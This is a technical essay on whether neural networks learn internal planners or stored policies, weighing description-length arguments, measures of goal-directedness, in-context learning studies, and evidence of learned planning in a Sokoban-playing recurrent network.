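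The agent description lengths in these comparisons exclude the planner. Orseau and colleagues work out the best moves for each balloon beforehand and don't count the bits needed to do so. Adding a route-finder of 4,640 bits would cancel every saving in the table. If each new system had its own goal and its own reactions, and describing it as an agent saved 9.9 bits, as on the straight path, it would take about 470 systems to offset the route-finder's length.

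In the general version of their theory, if the device descriptions include every possible program, one of them is an interpreter that can run any agent description. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. That length corresponds to K in the break-even formula, and many agents can share the interpreter.

The device descriptions are also a weak alternative because they don't include the balloon's position. A rule such as "move toward the balloon" uses a goal without searching, but the experiments don't include such a rule. So the results show that a goal can shorten a description, but not that planning does. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo. It plays well without any search, but "it wants to win" is still a much simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

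Their method avoids degenerate pairs by allowing only four goals, none of which is "make exactly these moves". Someone chose those four goals, and that choice serves as a normative assumption.

### Measures of goal-directedness since 2024

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare goal-based predictions with random choice instead of with a device. For a given utility function, they consider policies π_β that favor better actions more strongly as β increases. The score is

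max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions) ) ],

which is the number of bits that the goal saves on the observed actions, if the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If it always goes toward the cheese, the goal of getting cheese saves 1 bit. If it does so 80% of the time, the goal saves 0.28 bits.

Two of the absurd commuters have counterparts here. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit because β can be negative, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign could mark such cases. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. They avoid the second problem by defining utility only over outcomes, such as the mouse's position, and mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative.

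A high score is better evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal when the goal is hard to reach. In a windy grid beside a cliff, the best policy's score fell as the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, because more policies would do well with a larger goal. But because the comparison doesn't include a device, a simple reaction that takes the mouse to the cheese scores as high as a plan that takes it there.

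Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with the probability of drawing that policy directly. The logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second is the number of bits saved by describing the policy through a reward function. They also consider sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere and so favor policies that look far ahead.

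The ratio is hard to compute, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate it. They also trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 2 models that had learned from either one random token per text or all tokens. It could still tell the two kinds of model apart on a different set of math problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but it doesn't show that the trace is a goal.

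An agent can also miss its goal through lack of ability, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate from lack of effort. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Researchers in spring 2025 estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, such as measuring a block, and then set it a larger task, such as building the tallest tower. Most of the models fell short of full marks, often because they measured the blocks fewer times than when measuring was the whole task. For a shared planner, some of the corrections r may therefore reflect an agent's abilities rather than its goals. A second parameter for ability might then save more bits than a more detailed goal.

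Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or this piece now, and they see no general way to tell these goals apart. Description length offers a partial answer, since a more specific goal takes more bits and is worth including only if it improves predictions enough to save more bits than it adds. It helps less with their other problem, that agents react to each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, predicting what either will do requires predicting what it expects the other to do. In the methods that Rajcic and Søgaard review, the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Commuters who try to avoid each other's traffic would present the same difficulty. A route-finder that treats each driver separately would not model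 these reactions, so the corrections to its predictions would have to account for them.

Examining a system's internals can sometimes reveal its goals when its behavior does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because he seems confident. She would act the same way in both cases, but the algorithm that produced her action could show which explanation is true, provided that its variables represent what they appear to represent.

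*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. In its experiments, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids toward a goal square. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. A useless key distracted the model, which picked it up in 17% of runs and made 75% of its mistaken moves toward it. A description that listed the goal square as the model's only goal would need corrections for those moves.

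Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions, along with several upcoming moves. The activations held more information about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. This is closer to evidence of a planner than any score based on behavior alone. But a compiled policy could also encode the next few moves, so to show that the model had compared routes, a probe would have to find the ones it considered and rejected.

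## How the number of goals, the amount of data and the size of the model shift the balance

When agents share destinations, the number of tables needed depends on how many different destinations there are. If a thousand commuters in the 400-cell town all drive to the same hospital, one table predicts all of them. The break-even formula overcounts in this case because it adds another table of h bits for every agent.

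### Agents and distinct goals

Let G be the number of distinct goals among N agents, and suppose that agents with the same goal behave alike. Stored tables take G·h bits, and a planner takes K + G·g bits because it stores each goal once. Either way, the predictor also needs an index that records which agent has which goal. If the goals are equally common, the index takes N·log₂ G bits under both schemes, so it drops out of the comparison. The planner gives the shorter description when

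G > K / (h − g).

For 1,000 agents in the town, the number of bits depends on G as follows:

| Distinct goals | Stored tables | Planner and goals | Index, needed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 5,443 | 2,322 |
| 7 | 5,600 | 5,461 | 2,807 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 5,832 | 5,644 |
| 400 | 320,000 | 8,858 | 8,644 |

With five goals, the tables are about 1,400 bits shorter than the planner, and the difference would be the same with a million agents. The planner never saves more than about 311,000 bits, because once every cell is some agent's goal, new agents can't add another table.

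When agents share tables, their individual lapses no longer affect the comparison, because these lapses need correcting whether the forecast came from a table or from the planner. With a separate table for each agent, the break-even number rose from 7 agents to 18 when the planner mispredicted a quarter of all moves. With shared tables it stays at 7 goals, provided that the tables contain the same forecasts as the planner. The planner is still penalized only when everyone with the same goal departs from its forecast, for example by avoiding a street that the map shows as open.

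Agents who share a goal also fill in each other's tables. With ten observed cells per agent and a separate list for each, the planner broke even at 476 agents. If 1,000 agents are instead split equally among eight goals, and each is observed in ten random cells, the observations for one goal cover about 383 of the 400 cells, and listing those moves takes 765 bits. Eight goals are then enough for the planner to be shorter than the tables. Adding agents whose goals are already in the data therefore helps the planner only until the tables are full.

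### Optimization during training and at run time

Hubinger and colleagues give a different argument for why diversity favors search, based on effort instead of length. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training provides P bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. These bits can be used to tune the network's behavior directly, or to build a network that does x bits of optimization itself each time it runs, which takes f(x) bits.

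Suppose the environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has to divide its remaining P − f(x) bits among them, while the network can apply all x bits to whichever instance it faces. The total for each instance is

(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

If f is smooth and curves upward, the best x is where f′(x) = N. Training should keep improving the search until one more bit of search takes N bits of tuning, one for each instance. A larger N therefore means more search. P doesn't appear in the condition, so a longer training run changes the best x only if the shorter run couldn't reach it.

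Building x bits of search is better than building none when N > f(x)/x. Like the break-even number, this threshold is a fixed overhead divided by the saving per instance. The units differ, though, because a policy that is hard to find can be short to write down.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with evolution. Evolution had to tune plants directly for many different conditions, so it gave them simple policies, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out a response on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training systems on narrow tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely.

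They call this a toy model and list its assumptions. The resources needed to build a searcher must not depend on N, which they think is roughly true because search works much the same way everywhere. The available computing power limits x. N is somewhat vague because one environment can be divided into instances at several levels. For the commuters, the instances could be trips, drivers or destinations, and destinations best fit the requirement for completely distinct policies.

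That requirement is also the weakest part of the model. When no streets are missing, the rule "north, then east, then south, then west" works for all 400 destinations, so training doesn't have to split its effort among 400 separate rules. The model compares search only with separate policies. It leaves out compiled policies, which spread the effort of learning them over the instances, as search does.

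### Training on a mixture of tasks

The closest controlled experiments vary the number of things a network could memorize, though they don't involve planning. Researchers fix a set of tasks and train a transformer on many short sequences, each from one task that isn't identified. The network has to use the earlier part of a sequence to predict what comes next, an ability called *in-context learning*. The researchers then test it on the same tasks and on new ones. A task corresponds roughly to a commuter's goal, and a sequence to a few minutes of driving by an unidentified commuter.

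In the regression version, a task is a hidden list of d numbers, w. The network sees several inputs x, each with an output y = w·x plus noise, and must predict y for one more input. One ideal method keeps a list of all the training tasks, weights each by how well it fits the examples, and averages their predictions. The other assumes w could be any list drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks, and estimates it from the examples by ridge regression, a form of line fitting that pulls uncertain estimates toward zero.

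In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues found that transformers in this setting behaved like the first method when trained on few tasks, but past a threshold number of tasks they approached the second and could solve new problems. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) works out where this change occurs in a simplified transformer. When the number of examples, the amount of training and d all become large, the gap between the model's errors on new and old tasks shrinks to zero if there are more than d tasks. With fewer tasks, training leaves some directions in the space of tasks unexplored.

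The first method would need a number of tasks exponential in d before its stored list worked about as well on new tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to training tasks that favor some directions over others, and reports that the transition doesn't depend on which tasks the test uses.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that models like the simplified transformer can't represent the list-based method at all, so they can't show a network going back to it.

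### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested whether a trade-off between accuracy and complexity explains which method a transformer uses. They call the method that keeps a list of training tasks the *memorizing predictor*, and the one that assumes the whole distribution of possible tasks the *generalizing predictor*. They compared transformers with both in three settings:

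| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Works out which known urn the balls came from | Counts the balls so far, with a small allowance for unseen types |
| Linear regression | A hidden list of numbers | Averages the known lists that fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Recalls the item's label | Reads the label off a matching item in the sequence |

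The transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing predictor when trained on many. For intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalized first and then shifted to memorizing as training continued. This shift is puzzling at first because the memorizing predictor is more accurate on the training tasks, so one might expect training to favor it from the start.

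Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The natural logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is now the number of training steps, not the number of agents. ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The exponent α comes from assuming that a network's loss falls as a power of training time, so evidence builds up more slowly than data, and γ sets the overall rate.

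The last term stands for log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these by compressing the code and data for each predictor with several programs and taking the size of the smallest file. The exponent β allows for the possibility that complexity is harder or easier for a transformer to implement than the file size implies. The weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), so the two predictors have equal weight when η is zero.

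This is close to comparing two-part codes. If α were 0, β were 1 and γ only converted steps into observations, η would be the difference between the predictors' total description lengths, in natural-log units. The first term is the saving on the data, and the second is the extra length of the model. The fitted values of α and β therefore measure how far training departs from choosing the shortest description.

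The formula fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions at some combinations of training length and task diversity, then tested the formula on the others. Across 72 sets of combinations, the mean R² was 0.97 for regression, the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification. They also found that the formula fit well only when it included both the slowing of evidence and the penalty on complexity.

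It explains the return to memorization as well. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favors the generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with N and eventually overtakes it. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which this happens:

N* = (ΔK^β / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks make the memorizing predictor's list longer, which raises the numerator. They also tend to make the generalizing predictor almost as accurate as the list, which lowers the denominator. The exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the training time. In the urn experiments, the time to the switch did grow faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the switch could take longer than any realistic training run, and the network would seem to generalize permanently.

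Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a transformer closer to the generalizing predictor. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers drift slowly toward memorizing, even with many tasks.

A close fit with three adjustable numbers is good evidence that something like this trade-off describes the behavior, but weaker evidence that networks respond to description length itself. The exponent β can rescale the complexities considerably, and Wurgaft and colleagues call the simple link between file size and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation. They also chose settings in which two predictors account for nearly all of the network's behavior.

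### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the same pattern differently. They trained a small transformer on a classification task in which each sequence has 100 labelled items followed by one to label. The last item always appears among the 100, so the network can copy its label from the sequence or recall it from training. The network memorized the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more.

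Nguyen and Reddy argue that whether this network copies or memorizes depends on how fast it learns to do each, rather than on whether it has room to memorize. They model the network as two nearly independent parts, an attention layer that copies and later layers that memorize, whose outputs are added together. Early on, the copying part strengthens at a rate proportional to c/100, where 100 is the number of items in the sequence and c is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label.

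At the start, c is one half. If memorization brings it down to 0.01, copying develops fifty times more slowly, and if memorization becomes perfect first, copying never develops. More items slow memorization down, which keeps c high long enough for copying to develop. The memorizing part then improves slowly because there is little error left to correct, but it eventually learns the whole training set, which shows that it had enough capacity all along.

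In this account, the network later loses the ability to copy because of regularization, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost this ability only when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the rest of the network. They also say that capacity can decide the outcome in other architectures, and they derive a measure of which constraint applies.

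Results close to the threshold help separate the two explanations. There, the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues gives a blend of both predictors. Nguyen and Reddy's networks instead either memorized or generalized, depending on their random starting weights. Their theory predicts this because the time needed to learn copying is exponentially sensitive to those weights. Comparing description lengths can't explain why two runs on the same data differ. If speed matters this much, training could produce tables because it builds them faster, even when a shared planner is the shortest description of a town.

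### More agents or more data about each

Adding agents and watching the same agents for longer both produce more data, but they have different effects. Some experiments don't separate these effects. For example, in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026), a simplified transformer trained on 10 prompts memorized them and became worse on new ones, while one trained on 100 prompts kept improving. Each prompt had its own task, so the second network had ten times as many tasks as well as ten times as much data.

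Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, separate the two effects in a theory of the urn setting. Suppose there are D urns and V types of ball, and the training data contain n balls in total. Describing all the urns takes D(V − 1) free numbers. Even the best possible learner has to estimate these from the data, and its average loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the urns by about

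D(V − 1) / (2n).

The generalizing predictor is much simpler. It adds one to the count of each type and divides by the total. A learner can find this rule by estimating a table of V² numbers that turns counts into predictions. The estimation error after n balls is about V²/(2n). The rule is worth using once that error falls below i, the average information that earlier balls give about the next one. This takes about V²/(2i) balls, however many urns there are.

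Dividing both results by the number of urns gives the amount of data per urn, m = n/D. The general rule becomes useful at about

m = V² / (2iD),

while knowledge of the individual urns becomes useful at about m = V. Doubling the number of urns halves the first figure and leaves the second unchanged. The general rule's cost is shared, like the planner's K, so more urns mean that each has to supply less data to pay for it. An urn's own description has to pay for itself out of data about that urn. More agents therefore favor the general rule, and more data per agent favors individual knowledge.

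Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on collections of different sizes and found both scales where the theory predicted, without fitting any parameters. As the data grew, the networks' predictions for new urns improved and then deteriorated. The change came when n was about D·V, or 16,384 balls for 512 urns and 32 types of ball. With ten times as many balls, the best possible learner is within about 0.07 bits per ball of one given the exact mix of balls in each urn.

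This switch point grows in proportion to the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues found faster growth, but the two studies measured different things. Cagnetta and Christensen varied the amount of distinct data and chose the best training settings and stopping point for each amount. Wurgaft and colleagues counted the steps within a single training run, so their result also depends on how quickly the network learns.

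The length of each sequence at prediction time also matters. The number of balls needed to pick the right urn from D known ones grows only with log D, but estimating an unknown urn takes at least about V balls. The difference can be large for sequences in which order matters. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), an ideal predictor that stored the training tasks was close to its best after about 100 symbols, while one that estimated everything from the current sequence needed about 10,000 to perform comparably.

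The same tension appears in the town if each commuter has fixed personal habits. Suppose a commuter departs from the planner's forecast in 10% of cells, always in the same way. A planner that stores no personal exceptions needs about 0.63 bits of correction for each observed move, while a full table for that commuter takes 800 bits and predicts every move. Beyond about 1,260 moves per commuter, the tables give the shorter description, however many commuters there are.

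But after about 400 moves, adding a list of the commuter's exceptions to the planner is better than either option. The list takes only about 251 bits, and the total of 260 bits per commuter is still far below 800. Personal chess models needed thousands of games each, and they likewise still relied on what players have in common. More data per agent is therefore a reason to store something about each agent, but not necessarily to drop the shared part.

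### How the tasks are spread

The number of tasks may also be too crude a measure of diversity. Turnbull and Simon studied regression with kernel machines, which can only combine fixed features of the input, and found that they learn the memorizing predictor in stages. The machines first learn the average training task, then terms that depend on the tasks' average and spread, and last more complicated terms that depend on finer details of the collection of tasks. Stopping after the second stage gives approximately the generalizing predictor, so in this account a network generalizes because it hasn't finished learning to memorize.

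A perfectly bell-shaped distribution of tasks has none of the finer details. A large random sample comes close to one, which would explain why more tasks help, but a small, carefully chosen set can also do well. Turnbull and Simon picked four tasks in three dimensions, centered on zero and spread equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features trained on them began to generalize after about a million examples, and after a billion it still hadn't memorized the tasks.

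This is hard to explain by description length, because a list of four such tasks contains only twelve numbers. Some short descriptions are evidently hard to learn.

Transformers, which learn their own features, showed a related effect. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer networks on collections of 256 tasks each, with the same average and spread but different *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a bell curve. The network trained on ordinary random tasks was the first to memorize them. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization, and removing it kept the network generalizing for the whole run. Small differences in how well a perfect memorizer would have done didn't account for the delay.

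Goal diversity may likewise depend on where the goals are. A network might learn a general rule sooner from fifty workplaces scattered over the town than from fifty along one street, although none of these experiments involved routes.

### Estimators and planners

None of the generalizing predictors in this work is a planner. Ridge regression is a formula, the urn predictor counts, and the classifier copies a label, so they resemble the shared rules that don't involve search. The experiments can show when a network uses a shared method instead of separate records, but not whether that method would involve search if the task required it.

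"Memorizing" also means something narrower here than storing tables of moves. In regression, the memorizing predictor stores one list of numbers per task and multiplies it by the input, just as the generalizing predictor does with its estimate. The counterpart in the town is a list of known destinations. If the commuters have only five workplaces between them, listing the workplaces takes 43 bits, and specifying each commuter's goal to the planner then takes 2.3 bits instead of 8.6. The list therefore saves bits when there are seven or more commuters. A network that returned to memorizing in this sense would still contain the planner.

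The urns are closer to stored habits, since a random mix of balls has no shorter description than the mix itself. Commuters' routes all depend on the same map, so a shared method can shorten their description more than it could in any of these experiments.

### Larger models

The size of a network doesn't change the length of a description, but it limits which descriptions the network can store. For 400 goals in the town, leaving out the index, the planner takes 8,858 bits and the tables take 320,000. A network with room for 5,000 bits could store tables for six of the goals but not the planner. One with room for 100,000 bits could store the planner, but tables for only 125 goals. With room for a million bits, either would fit, so the planner would no longer be necessary and would need some other advantage, such as a bias toward simplicity.

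The results from Wurgaft and colleagues fit the second half of this. They varied the width of the layers that follow attention and found that wider networks memorized more. In their formula, β fell exponentially with width. A small change in β makes a large difference. With complexities of 10,000 and 1,000 bits, K_M^β − K_G^β is 9,000 when β is 1 but only 68 when β is 0.5. They conclude that larger models may penalize complexity less. But they estimated β by fitting the formula to behavior, so its decline could also reflect wider networks memorizing faster, which would fit Nguyen and Reddy's explanation.

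A larger model also needs enough data to use its extra capacity. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two simplified transformers on tasks where the output follows a curve instead of a straight line. The smaller one has 1,024 weights in its attention layer. It works on the 32 original input numbers and then learns the shape of the curve. The larger one has about 312,000 weights and first expands each input into 559 fixed features. Both were trained on the same 24 tasks.

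| Training prompts | Model | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Smaller | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Larger | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Smaller | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Larger | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With less data, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on both the training tasks and new ones. With more data, it did better on the training tasks but still much worse on new ones. The models also differ in design, so size may not fully explain these results. According to the theory Gu and colleagues derived for both models, the larger one's advantage on the training tasks disappears as the number of tasks grows.

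## How planning depth and the cost of running a planner shift the balance

A table of moves for one goal in the 400-cell town takes at most 800 bits, two for each cell. In a game such as chess, each extra step of looking ahead multiplies the number of situations a table has to cover, while the planner's program stays almost the same length.

### How fast the table grows

Suppose an agent plays a game that lasts d steps, with four options at each step, and looks ahead to the end before every move. Accidents can put the agent on any branch, so the predictor needs a move for every decision point, not only those along the best line of play. There are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(d−1) = (4^d − 1)/3 decision points, and each move takes 2 bits.

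Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe the planner and the rules of the game, and 8 bits to state each agent's own goal.

| Depth | Decision points | Bits in one agent's table | Agents needed for the planner to be shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2,501 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | 148 |
| 4 | 85 | 170 | 31 |
| 5 | 341 | 682 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,365 | 2,730 | 2 |
| 7 | 5,461 | 10,922 | 1 |

At depth 7 the planner is worth storing for a single agent. Without the accidents, the predictor could instead list the seven moves the agent actually makes in 14 bits.

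The calculation also assumes that no short rule can predict the best moves without searching. The moves can't be truly random, since a 5,000-bit program produces them all, and in real games they usually follow patterns. Suppose a 500-bit rule of thumb predicts 90% of the moves. Correcting its errors takes 0.63 bits per decision point, so at depth 7 the rule and its corrections take about 3,900 bits, and the planner is no longer worth storing for one agent. At depth 8 they take about 14,200 bits, so the planner is worth storing again. A partial pattern therefore delays the planner's advantage by about one level of depth, provided that the rule stays as accurate in longer games. A pattern that predicts every move, as in tic-tac-toe, removes the advantage.

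Repeated positions can slow the table's growth much more. In the town, going north and then east leads to the same cell as going east and then north. An agent can reach at most 85 cells in up to six moves, so a table for seven steps needs 170 bits instead of 10,922. Depth helps the planner far more in chess, where the number of positions keeps multiplying.

An agent may also plan fewer steps ahead than the game lasts. An agent that looks two steps ahead in a seven-step game still faces 5,461 decision points, but each move depends only on what lies within those two steps. A rule about nearby features may describe such an agent well, and the planner then loses much of its advantage.

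### Charging for running time

None of these figures include the time the planner takes to run. Ignoring time can favor absurdly slow programs. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it repeatedly until it happens to be in order.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reposted paper from 1984, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In bits, the complexity of an output x is

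Kt(x) = the minimum of length(p) + log₂ time(p), over all programs p that print x.

Doubling the running time therefore costs the same as adding one bit to the program.

A trial-and-error search for the program explains the logarithm. Suppose a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of its time. A program that needs t steps will finish once the computer has done about t·2^l steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. Levin's measure is thus the logarithm of the time this search takes to find the answer. For problems with easily checked answers, the search is as fast as any algorithm up to a constant factor, but *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, warns that the constant is too large for practical use.

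This measure barely penalizes search. At depth 6 the planner examines 4⁶ = 4,096 final positions, and log₂ 4,096 is 12, so counting time raises its length from 5,000 bits to about 5,012. Taking a hundred times as long to examine each position would add less than 7 more bits. Making a million predictions would add about 20 bits to either the planner or a lookup table. Each further level of depth adds 2 bits for the planner's time and quadruples the size of the table.

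A penalty proportional to running time adds much more to the planner's total. At one bit per final position, the total at depth 7 would be 21,384 bits, about twice the length of one agent's table. Searching deeper wouldn't help, because the table takes only about two thirds of a bit per final position. Adding agents would help, and if the penalty applies to the time for a single prediction, two agents are enough to make the planner shorter than their tables at depth 7.

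A fixed time limit rules out any program that exceeds it, however short the program is. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys research on questions such as whether some program of at most s bits can print a given string within t steps. With a limit of 10,000 steps and one step per final position, the planner could run at depth 6 but not at depth 7, the depth at which it became worth storing for a single agent.

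Goldberg and colleagues also distinguish between recognizing that a short, fast program exists and finding it. An efficient way to recognize that one exists doesn't necessarily give an efficient way to find it. So a training process may be unable to find a planner even when one satisfies the limit.

### Search in a network with a fixed number of layers

A neural network's limit is closer to the fixed kind. A feedforward network passes its input through each layer once, so it does the same amount of computation for every input. Any search it contains uses layers that could have held a better set of direct responses.

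Ivan Vendrov used this point against the maze argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Human programmers tend to write short programs to save their own time, and short programs often use search. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is fixed, so a shorter program doesn't free any layers and a slower one may not fit. Vendrov concluded that training is much less likely to produce search than the compression argument suggests, except perhaps in domains like random mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

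*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training program's winter 2022 cohort, notes that a search procedure repeats the same operation many times. A feedforward network can't send a layer's output back through the same layer, so it has to store a separate copy of the operation for each repetition.

Having to copy part of the planner can change the depth calculation. Suppose the repeated part takes 1,000 of the planner's 5,000 bits, and the network needs one copy for each of seven levels. The total is then 4,000 + 7 × 1,000 = 11,000 bits, slightly more than the 10,922-bit table. At depth 8 the planner takes 12,000 bits and the table 43,690, so with copies the planner becomes smaller than the table at depth 8 instead of depth 7. This assumes each copy handles a whole level of the tree at once. If the network instead examined the 16,384 final positions at depth 7 one after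 another, with a separate copy for each, the copies would take over 16 million bits.

The copies matter because training adjusts each layer's weights separately, so the network has to learn the same operation seven times. They don't lengthen the shortest description, which could state the operation once and add "repeat seven times".

The essay therefore expects networks to contain a messy collection of rules of thumb with some features of search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably doesn't work through a tree of moves in that time, but years of searching such trees have shaped their quick judgment. In the terms used for predictors, that judgment is mostly a compiled policy. The essay also predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems, mazes or chess won't rediscover the step-by-step algorithms people use for them.

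### Replies to the argument from computation

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that critics picture search too crudely. (The username belongs to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth.) Trying out complete plans and discarding the bad ones is indeed wasteful, but people rarely plan that way. Someone fitting in a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce and shops are plentiful, and picks the shop afterwards. Even ordinary route-finding programs don't list whole routes from Los Angeles to Seattle. They find routes to places in between and build on those.

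Much of the saving comes from *heuristics*, rules of thumb that direct the search. One general way to produce a heuristic is to drop some of the problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. If a program ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the solution is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps it decide which corridors to try first. If a heuristic could rule out two of the four options at every step of the seven-step game, the planner would have to examine 128 final positions instead of 16,384.

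johnswentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for road trips between almost any two towns. In the break-even formula, such heuristics belong to the shared length K and not to each agent's g, so many agents can share one set. They make K somewhat longer, but they may let the planner run within a limit that would otherwise exclude it.

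Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so one procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve each part. On this view, compact networks should favor a planner that works for many goals, even if they only ever pursue one goal.

Vendrov called the point about heuristics a strong argument and became considerably more willing to expect learned search. But he noted that a procedure can call itself only in a recurrent network, one that feeds its results back through the same layers. He also maintained that the compression argument was wrong for current training methods, because the usual penalty favors small weights, which are not the same as a short description. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two might be closely related. According to his unpublished calculations,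 networks that use fewer independent features occupy wider regions of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach them. Vendrov agreed that a proof of this would settle much of the disagreement.

Part of the dispute is about the definition of search. johnswentworth counts anything that turns a wide range of goals into plans as general-purpose search. Oliver Sourbut objected that this includes solving equations by a fixed formula, which compares no alternatives. The definition would also include the directional rule for the town, so even if training favors search in this broad sense, it may not favor a planner over a compiled policy.

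### Recurrence and written-out reasoning

A recurrent network can store one step of a search and reuse it, so its seven-level planner would take 5,000 bits instead of 11,000. It can also take more steps on a harder problem if allowed to run longer.

Transformers reuse weights in a more limited way. Each layer applies the same weights at every position in the text in parallel, so within a layer one use can't build on the result of another. Successive layers can still carry out successive steps. In the discussion of *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, one reader cited experiments in which a 12-layer transformer, given a few examples of a new task, did about as well as a small network trained on those examples for 5,000 steps. The reader took this as evidence that the layers perform something like gradient descent. The essay's writers were less convinced, and nobody in the discussion claimed that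 the transformer was comparing courses of action.

A transformer can loop by writing out its reasoning. After each word, the model runs again with the same weights and reads everything it has written so far. If it has 50 layers and writes 1,000 words of reasoning, it does 50,000 layers of computation in sequence, counting each word as one run. It could work out a driver's route one junction at a time, note a dead end and try another road. But only what it writes gets back to its first layer, so the text has to hold the intermediate results. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepts that models prompted to think step by step can do fairly complicated reasoning, and says its other arguments would need rethinking if architectures became more recurrent.

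### Planning in Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce a planner comes from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019 and trained it by trial and error, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

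Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters. Its three layers run three times per move, giving nine layers of computation from three stored ones. They trained probes to predict future moves from the network's activations, and one probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they changed the activations to alter this probe's prediction, the network's moves changed to match in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of three alternative directions worked.

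The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step carried a small penalty. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles and raised the proportion of levels solved by 4.7%. The plan that the probe read grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles, compared with 1.37 at other times.

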